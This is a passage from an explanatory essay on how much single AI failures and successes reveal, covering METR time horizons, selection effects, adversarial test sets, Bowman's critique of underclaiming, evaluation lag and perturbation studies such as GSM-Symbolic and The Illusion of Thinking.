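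Critics who want to show that progress has stalled would therefore do better to test models on long tasks than to collect mistakes on short ones. Waiting would also help. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, and 30 long tasks would be enough to distinguish that from no growth. Long tasks are expensive to make, though, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite behind the figures for Opus 4.6, has only 31 that take a person eight hours or more.

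Very high reliability is even harder to measure. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that finding a model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so it could easily complete a much smaller set without one. The tasks also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero.

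### Why ten runs are not ten tasks

Running one task repeatedly takes much less work than making new ones, but it provides less evidence because the runs share everything that makes the task easy or hard for that model. When METR ran a model several times on a task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Fithian calculated that this would happen about 60% of the time if runs were independent and only task length mattered.

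Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ, between runs of the same task. For estimating a model's average success rate, n runs of one task are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. The three-way split that METR found in GPT-5's results near its horizon (always right, always wrong or mixed) gives a rough idea of ρ. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, ρ would be about two thirds. Six runs of one task would then be worth about 1.4 independent tasks, and a thousand runs would be worth only 1.5.

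Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether a failure is a fluke, as felix089's were for GPT-5 and the car wash.

Similar tasks overlap in the same way. METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The car wash question and the earlier version with a repair shop belong to one family, so getting both wrong is not much worse than getting one wrong.

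The results of different models are also correlated. felix089 found 42 models that chose to walk, but those failures are far from independent. If one chatbot gets the question wrong, others that learned from similar text are likely to get it wrong too.

### How well anyone knows the horizons

The calculations so far treat Opus 4.6's horizon as known, but Cotra reported a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

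METR produces these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a set of task families at random from the ones it has, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. The interval is therefore wide when the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval originally ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. After METR enlarged the suite and doubled the number of long tasks, the interval shrank to about 3 to 12 hours.

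A few tasks can still change a result a lot. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about twelve hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code, at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The bootstrap also treats the human completion times as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true task length. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for this kind of uncertainty widens the intervals by another 14%.

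In METR's January note, one of the method's main authors said they had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, which is nearly twice as long. One more failure certainly can't distinguish between these values if the whole task suite can't.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because a set of tasks that happens to be too hard or too easy affects both. The comparison is much clearer when the models are years apart. METR's interval for the original GPT-4, from 2023, is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and even the lowest plausible horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 46 times the top of that range. METR can therefore be fairly confident about the trend even though it is unsure about every point on it. Anyone who doubts that horizons grew between 2023 and 2026 has to explain that gap, and one more wrong answer doesn't explain it.

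### Whether strange failures should count for more

The car wash question is not a ten-minute software task, and many people will feel that these calculations miss what is wrong with the answer. A chatbot that recommends walking seems not to know what a car wash is for, and that seems worse than an ordinary bug in a program.

A strange failure deserves extra weight if it is much more likely when a system lacks some ability than when it has it. Strangeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a failure can be equally rare either way. Suppose some bizarre answer turned up once in a million questions, both among systems with everyday understanding and among systems without it. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the answer would be no evidence about everyday understanding.

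GPT-5 chose walking in three of felix089's ten runs. Suppose that a model with no understanding of the question would guess, and so be wrong half the time. How strongly those three answers favour guessing depends on how often a model that does understand the question would slip:

| Slip rate of a model that understands | What three wrong answers in ten favour |
|---|---|
| 1% | Guessing, by about 1,000 to 1 |
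| 10% | Guessing, by about 2 to 1 |
| 20% | Understanding, by about 1.7 to 1 |

Depending on the assumed slip rate, the same ten answers can be overwhelming evidence that GPT-5 was guessing or mild evidence that it was not. People who find the failure decisive are probably assuming a rate near the top of the table. That is about right for humans, since METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. Nobody has shown that the same rate holds for language models, and METR's results on very easy tasks are a reason to doubt it. A critic who argues that a strange failure is strong evidence needs some estimate of how often a capable model would make the same mistake.

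A failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability and still be weak evidence about a trend. Suppose that models without everyday understanding fail a certain question half the time, and models with it fail 1% of the time. A failure then favours a lack of understanding by 50 to 1. Suppose also that a model has a 60% chance of lacking this understanding if its time horizon has stopped growing, and a 50% chance if its horizon has doubled. The chance of failure is then about 30% if the horizon has stopped growing and 26% if it has doubled, so the failure favours no growth by only 1.2 to 1. It would count heavily against the trend only if models almost always gained the missing ability as their horizons grew.

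## How selection shapes which failures and successes are seen

A likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 applies to a failure on a task that a tester drew at random. The failures that spread online rarely start that way. People try many questions and post the ones that go wrong. If a model's error rate is e and people make N independent attempts, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)^N

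If a model has a 0.1% chance of error on each question, someone who asks it 5,000 questions has an over 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

A failure reveals less about the model the longer people searched for it. The table compares a model that fails 0.1% of prompts with a better one that fails 0.01%.

| Prompts tried | Chance of a failure, worse model | Chance of a failure, better model | Finding one favours the worse model by |
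|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 6.6 to 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 to 1 |

Suppose a million prompts would produce about 1,000 failures from one model and 100 from a better one. People could fill a long, damning thread with either model's failures, so a reader who sees one screenshot, or even twenty, can hardly tell which model produced them.

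felix089 avoided part of this problem by reporting results for all 53 models and repeating the runs. But nobody knows how many everyday puzzles people tried before the car wash question caught on.

Selection weakens claims about rates, and most disputes about how good AI is are about rates. One failure still refutes the claim that a system always succeeds, and one success still establishes that it can succeed, however long it took to find the example.

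### Test sets made of failures

Some researchers deliberately collect failures by asking people to question a model and keeping only the examples it gets wrong. The result is called an *adversarially collected test set*. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) explained why a low score on such a test is not a sign of low ability. The model used to collect the examples scores zero by construction, as long as it makes any mistakes at all, and similar models will also score badly, however able they are.

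Test writers could also select questions that a particular person gets wrong. Many questions about language have debatable answers, so even a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority. That reader would score 0% on a test made only of the questions where they disagreed.

In a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman argues that these tests can also mislead people about which of two models is better. Suppose models A and B each answer 95% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. A would score 0% and B about 95% on a test made from A's mistakes, and the scores would be reversed on a test made from B's. Bowman still thinks the method is promising for producing training data and for studying how models behave.

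Researchers have cited such scores without mentioning how the tests were made. One of Bowman's examples is a paper that used them to say that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

### A 2017 failure that outlived its models

Bowman uses *underclaiming* to mean describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. His main example is a failure from 2017, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, by adding sentences that resembled the question but did not answer it. These additions fooled many of the best systems but not people. The table gives the scores Bowman collected, which measure, out of 100, how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

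| Version of the test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Most damaging of several added sentences | 39 | 64 | 69 |

The last two rows differ mainly in selection. Trying several sentences and keeping the worst result cost ReasoNet another 11 points.

Within two years, newer models had cut the error rate on both versions by about half. But researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest technology. An award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

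Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later that year. The choice of model could greatly affect the results. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with much the same methods, scored 96%.

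Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, including when they warn that it is biased. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for powerful systems if they misjudge the current ones. He proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
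2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in the area;
3. whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

He chose not to ask the same of successes, because developers deliberately repeat old successes with each new model and try to avoid old failures. That is a good reason to worry less about the age of a success, but not to drop the third item, since a company can pick a test that suits its model just as a critic can pick one that doesn't.

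### Resistance to hype, or ordinary incentives

The paper's first version, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* (2021), explained underclaiming as a well-meant effort to avoid feeding hype. Some readers thought ordinary academic incentives explained it better. A researcher with a new method wants existing methods to look bad so that the improvement looks large, and also needs a problem that existing systems haven't solved. Careless citation also contributes, because few people check a paper once it has become the usual one to cite for a point.

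Selection fits several of Bowman's examples better than his own explanation does. Some of the papers he criticised cited an old failure because they were introducing a method for fixing it. The researchers can hardly have been trying to play down what language technology can do, since they were reporting that it could now do more.

Bowman agreed with much of this and said he had chosen the charitable explanation partly to keep the people he was criticising on his side. He added that a growing share of papers in the field analysed existing models and had no new method to promote. Those authors have different incentives, but a paper reporting a surprising weakness is probably still easier to publish than one that finds no such weakness.

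If the readers were right, underclaiming will continue after the hype fades. The same incentives encourage a company launching a model to overclaim, because the new method it wants to look good is its own.

### Whether the lag persists in 2026

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, has since measured the lag on a much larger scale, across 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. The median age of the newest model in each publication was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. By 2026, 97% of the publications came out after the developer had released a successor to that model.

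A lag of 531 days is about half the three years Bowman found, but models now improve faster. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, three years covered about five doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, 531 days covers nearly five. By that measure, a typical evaluation is about as out of date as it was in 2021.

Slow peer review is only part of the cause. Of the journal articles published after the model they tested had a successor, 81% were already behind when the journal received them. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average lag in medicine grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials were especially far behind, mostly because many tested models from families that developers had stopped updating. This was true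 of 62% of the trials that named a model, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, but there were only 22 of them.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing, since age alone doesn't show how much weaker a model is. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

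Readers of these papers may not notice how old the evidence is. The most common main model in papers from early 2026 was GPT-4o, released in 2024, followed by GPT-4, released in 2023. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

They also found no significant difference in model strength between papers with negative and positive conclusions, so critics don't seem to be picking old models to make AI look bad. But even if both kinds of paper lag equally behind the newest models, readers can still end up too pessimistic, because later models can usually still do what older ones could and often fix their failures.

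A survey of failures lags behind current models because the papers it collects tested older ones. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) published *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* in February 2026, drawing mostly on work from 2023 to 2025. Their examples of state-of-the-art models that struggle with physics are o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and January 2025. They call some failures "fundamental", meaning they come from how language models are built. If so, newer models of the same design should keep failing, but results from older models can't show whether they do.

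Other recent work is more current or more open about its limits. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (May 2026) studied GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all less than a year old. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) classifies the errors in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model that the author used because it was available. The author says so, which satisfies most of Bowman's rule and lets readers judge how much those eight proofs reveal about the kind of AI that solved the unit distance problem.

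### How successes get selected

The search formula also applies to successes. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, someone who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one solution to show an audience. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) points out that evaluators often ignore how much a model's answers vary from run to run.

Companies have more control over selection than critics do, because they decide which demonstrations to film, which benchmark results to announce and how many attempts the model gets. The number of attempts can change a score substantially. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 programming problems on its first attempt, but 16% after seeing its errors and trying again. Programmers work that way too, so 16% may be the more useful figure. But a critic could truthfully report 0% and an advocate 16%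 for the same model on the same problems.

A high score can also depend on a few favourable items. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks, using a simulation without some of the browser's defences. The model fully succeeded 72% of the time, but nearly all of those successes used the same two bugs, and the rate fell to 4.4% when those bugs were removed. Repeating only the 72% figure is misleading, even though the figure is correct.

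Checking a benchmark for tasks that inflate scores doesn't always change the results much. *BenchChecker* (2026) filtered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, to keep only the more credible tasks. One leading system had fixed 394 of the original 500 (79%) and 130 of the 174 that remained (75%). On bugs that take a person between one and four hours to fix, its score fell further, from 45% to 36%, but only 25 of those bugs remained after filtering.

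Some selected successes are still strong evidence. The solution of the unit distance problem would be impressive even if it were the best of a thousand attempts, but it can't show how often AI solves problems of that difficulty. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many similar problems people gave to AI without success.

### Counting instead of searching

Someone who searches for failures can preserve most of the evidence by reporting how many they found and how many prompts they tried. Suppose one model fails on 0.1% of prompts and another on 0.01%, and someone tries 5,000 random prompts on one of them. The report "I found a failure" favours the worse model by 2.5 to 1, whereas "I found five failures in 5,000 prompts", which takes no extra testing, favours it by about 1,100 to 1.

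The prompts also have to fairly represent the skills and subjects being tested. Bowman recommends deciding which skills and subjects matter, hiring careful people to collect a representative sample of them, and checking every item, which he calls the hard, slow, boring way. A search for failures can still help by suggesting what to include. Representative sampling also protects against tests that make models look better than they are, as long as the testers choose the sample before they see how any model does on it.

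Failure rates can be much higher when testers hunt for failures than when they sample typical use. *LatentMD* (2026) studies a formatting mistake in which text that a model puts inside a marked block closes the block too early. When the instructions forced models to use such a block, the original nine models failed 95.5% of the time. On 30 prompts that were more natural, their failure rates ranged from 3.4% to 17.9%. Both results are useful, but only the second gives any idea of how often a user would see the mistake.

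Small studies can also report their total number of trials. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives the exact versions of the three models it tested and reports 45 trials, five for each model in each of three settings. It warns that five trials are too few to rank the models. For larger studies, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting how researchers tested a model. Of the full papers they checked on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% say whether it was switched on.

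### Retesting old failures

Another way to find out whether a failure still matters is to run the same test on newer models. The best-known retests use examples from Gary Marcus. In January 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. For instance, it gave five as the total of two trophies plus one more. Later that year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one example, a person drinks a glass of cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues the story with the person's death.

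In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on a sample from both lists and reported the results in *My Bet*. In 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-4.

| Original failures | Retested on | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by GPT-2 | GPT-3 (2022 version) | 5 to 7, depending on how strictly one marks |
| 6 by GPT-3 | GPT-3 (2022 version) | 4.5, with half a mark for one answer |
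| All 15 | GPT-4 | 15 |

Famous failures are also a biased sample, because developers know about them and can train models to avoid them. Several people who commented on the GPT-4 results suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. Others doubted it, noting that the web pages a model might have learned from mostly contained the wrong answers. Alexander had tried both the original prompts and similar ones, and found no sign of a patch. The GPT-4 tester also tried similar prompts for a couple of examples, and GPT-4 did just as well on them. These checks make it unlikely that OpenAI simply stored the answers, but they can't rule out extra training on the same kind of problem.

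Sometimes a reported failure comes from one model when a better one is already on sale. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd reran some newer examples from Marcus in February 2025. GPT-4o had left out several US states when asked for a table of all of them. OpenAI's o1, available to anyone paying $20 a month, listed all 50 and made none of the other mistakes Marcus had found.

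Marcus accepted in 2022 that newer models were getting his earlier examples right, but he thought the underlying problem remained. Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes his reply that, given GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical reasoning "within a day of playing around with it". This is a better claim than a screenshot of a failure because it limits the search time. Two people each trying one prompt a minute for eight hours would try 960 prompts. They would find about ten failures if the model got 1% of their prompts wrong, but only about one if it got 0.1% wrong. If critics recorded how long it took them to break each new model, they could also track the trend in those times.

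The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the examples on different grounds in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He sees them as tests of the scientific hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, not as benchmarks. For that purpose, researchers should look for revealing failures, and how rare those failures are matters less. But failures found this way can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3, let alone a later model, gets things wrong.

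Any collection of failures will include some bad luck, so some of the failures will disappear on a retest even if nothing has improved. For example, GPT-5 got the car wash question wrong in three of felix089's ten runs. Someone who saw one of those wrong answers and asked GPT-5 again would probably have got the right one, and might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Similarly, successes picked from many runs will tend to look worse the second time. A fair retest therefore runs the old model again alongside the new one. It should also include tasks that the old model got right, in case the new model gets some of them wrong.

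Researchers can't always rerun an old model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, had to revise its findings because several results for leading models did not replicate. The repeat tests used the same prompts and software six weeks later, and nobody had announced a new version of the models.

Some failures persist. *LatentMD* reran its formatting test unchanged on seven newer models, and six of them still failed at least 96% of the time when the instructions forced them to use a block. GPT-4 fixed Marcus's examples, but a prediction that the next generation would fix this problem too would have been wrong.

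Nobody seems to have tracked a large, representative set of published failures to find out what share were fixed in later models. Gringras and Salahshoor, who have records of 18,574 evaluations, leave rerunning the tests to future work. For now, the evidence consists of a few short lists of failures, chosen mostly because they were famous and retested mostly by people who expected the new models to pass.

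## Whether a wrong answer shows a missing ability

A model that fails a task on every retest may lack the ability the tester had in mind, or it may have the ability but fail because of something about the test.

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a person or system does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020) explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" and lose track of long sentences with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention and working memory are limited. When the same people fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

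Firestone, a psychologist, wants researchers to take as much care with machines as they take with infants and animals. When psychologists showed babies objects floating in mid-air, the babies stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected things to fall. Babies still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but that may simply be because they can't control their hands well.

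Careful tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

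Some machine errors look different when we account for the constraints of the test. Image classifiers have confidently labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "nothing in particular". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

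### Other reasons a model can fail

In Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, competence means the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the question of whether a machine knows anything. Many things besides a lack of competence can make a language model fail:

- The wording can add a second task. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking which of two sentences is better, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to give a verdict on grammar.
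- The input can be in a format that the model handles badly. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave OpenAI's o3 a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. It solved 77% when the grids came as numbers and 6% when they came as pictures.
- The model may lack a tool. When o3 could run Python code, its score on the pictures rose to 29%.
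- The answer may have to be very long, or in a form that the model can't produce. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't reply in the format of a test about other people's beliefs may still give the right answer the highest probability.
- The model may get too little computation. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With a few steps of internal computation it favoured "jars", and with more steps it favoured "glow sticks".
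- Two processes inside the model can interfere. A small network learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but went on making mistakes until further training had cleared out the answers it had memorised.
- The model may be unlucky, since it picks its words partly at random.

Comparisons with people can also be unequal. In one study, people beat language models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

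It isn't always clear whether a difficulty is an obstacle to showing an ability or part of the ability itself. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles, such as continuing a pattern from ABC, when the alphabet was scrambled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do unreliably without running code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

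An ingenious enough person could explain away any failure like this. The explanation is useful only if it predicts that the model will succeed once the obstacle is gone. Even then, a hidden ability doesn't help someone who has to rely on the system as it is, so a hospital that needs a model to read pictures should care about the 6%.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system has an ability if it can succeed under suitable conditions. One clean success is therefore enough to show that it has the ability, while one failure shows only that it did not succeed under the conditions of that attempt. For example, someone who plays a difficult piano piece from beginning to end can play it, but someone who breaks down halfway through may also be able to play it and just be nervous.

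Critics can reply that a success doesn't show an ability if it came from memory, a lucky guess or a shortcut. *Agentic Large Language Models* states that the result of a single test neither establishes a capacity nor proves its absence. A success is stronger evidence than a failure only when these other explanations are implausible. The AI that solved the unit distance problem can't have copied the answer, because nobody had one. A right answer to a well-known puzzle is much weaker evidence, since the AI may have memorized it.

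Beger, Mitchell and colleagues found a case where a model got the right answer for the wrong reason. Each of their puzzles, from a collection called ConceptARC, shows a few pairs of grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received each colour as a number from 0 to 9. Its rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it ignored where the colours were in the row.

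To find out how common this was, Beger and colleagues gave three models 480 puzzles about simple concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked for a rule as well as an answer, then judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended idea. The table shows the results when models could run Python code.

| Model | Right answers, grids as numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, grids as pictures | Intended rule found, grids as pictures |
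|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% | 7% | 14% |

People working from pictures got 73% of the answers right, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. On the number version, o3 scored slightly higher than people did, but its score overstated how often it had grasped the idea. But on the picture version, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their scores understated what they had understood.

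These figures are less exact than they look. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. A model's stated rule may also not be how it solved the puzzle, although the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. When they ran the models three times on 48 of the puzzles, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. So a model that uses a shortcut on a puzzle once may not use it on the same puzzle again. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models.

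Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a machine lacks an ability because it does the task differently from people. A model that adds numbers by a strange but general method can still add. Claude's rule falls short of that standard because giving the colours different numbers could change its answer, even though a person looking at the grid would see the same puzzle. In preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues, models seemed to depend on the usual colour numbers in two related benchmarks.

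### Changing details that should not matter

Renumbering the colours is an example of a *perturbation study*, which changes test items in ways that should not matter and measures how much the score changes. The original items serve as a control condition, which an isolated failure lacks. According to Song and colleagues, research on reasoning failures typically starts with simple, striking tests and moves on to larger, systematic ones.

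Such a study could start with the car wash question. A researcher might pair it with a question about visiting a bakery 50 metres away, where walking is the sensible answer. If a model recommended walking for both questions in many such pairs, it would seem to be responding to the distance and not to the purpose of the trip.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known perturbation study from Apple. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates in which a computer could change the names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, arranged in 50 sets of 100.

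Scores varied a good deal between sets, with a gap of more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst for Google's Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, since they would not expect it from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But a gap that size is weak evidence of anything unusual. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets.

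The comparison with the original questions is more informative, because chance should raise scores as often as it lowers them. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than they typically did on the altered versions. The drop was large for some small models but negligible for GPT-4o. Some of the original questions may have been in the training data.

The study's most famous question adds an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Details like this lowered the score of every model tested, with the largest drop, about 65%, for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The score of o1-preview, one of the strongest models, also dropped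 significantly.

This is much better evidence than a screenshot of the kiwi answer, because it measures the effect of one change over many questions. It shows that irrelevant details misled the models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues also suggested that the models could not reason logically at all and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. They offered a milder explanation too, that the models had learned from problems in which every detail was needed. A model trained on such problems may use every number in the kiwi question and get it wrong even if it can reason.

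One of the paper's own follow-up tests gives some support to the milder explanation. Models saw eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, before answering the version that had it. Several did no better, but others improved a lot, including some that were weaker on the ordinary questions. The models that improved could evidently ignore the detail under the right conditions.

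Newer models do well on the original problems. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on problems mainly from GSM8K and MATH, a harder benchmark. Every model solved at least 94.7% of them. The test did not include the altered questions, so the scores don't show whether an irrelevant detail about kiwis would still mislead the models.

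Sun and colleagues also asked the models to grade solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Some of these solutions left out a necessary step or argued in a circle. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that justified its answer with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". As controls, the researchers included sound solutions and solutions with wrong answers, and the models graded at least 90% of each correctly. When the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, o1 detected that something was wrong only 25% of the time, GPT-5 52% and Claude Fable 5 83%. People did so 75% of the time, on a set drawn only from the easier benchmark, where they solved 81% of the problems themselves.

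The models gave near-perfect answers but were worse at checking simple arguments, a weakness that their answers alone would probably not have revealed. The controls show that the grading format is unlikely to explain the gap. In tests on four smaller models, replacing the internal representation of a right answer with that of a wrong one often changed the model's verdict on the reasoning too, which suggests that the answer influences the verdict. The weakness is real but has shrunk, since the newest models are much better at checking arguments than o1 was.

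### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its replies

A more controversial study from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested how reasoning models' scores fall as puzzles get larger. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. The study used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules, and ran each model 25 times at each size. It isn't strictly a perturbation study, because a larger puzzle should be harder.

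Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

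Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero. On River Crossing they mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

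The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It makes three main objections:

1. Long solutions run into limits on output. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
2. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the study had marked models as failing at impossible puzzles.
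3. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials.

The second objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues now limit their analysis to puzzles with five pairs or fewer, and point out that the models already failed with three pairs.

Their answer on output limits is fairly convincing. Lawsen estimates that the models had room for the full solution up to about 12 disks, but their accuracy collapsed well before that. He suggests that they chose to stop early. But stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and in the failed eight-disk attempts the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

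Random slips over a long list of moves don't explain the collapse either. If a model finishes 95% of five-disk puzzles and slips at the same rate per move on larger ones, it should finish about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but DeepSeek-R1 finished 18%. It did worse when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of words.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

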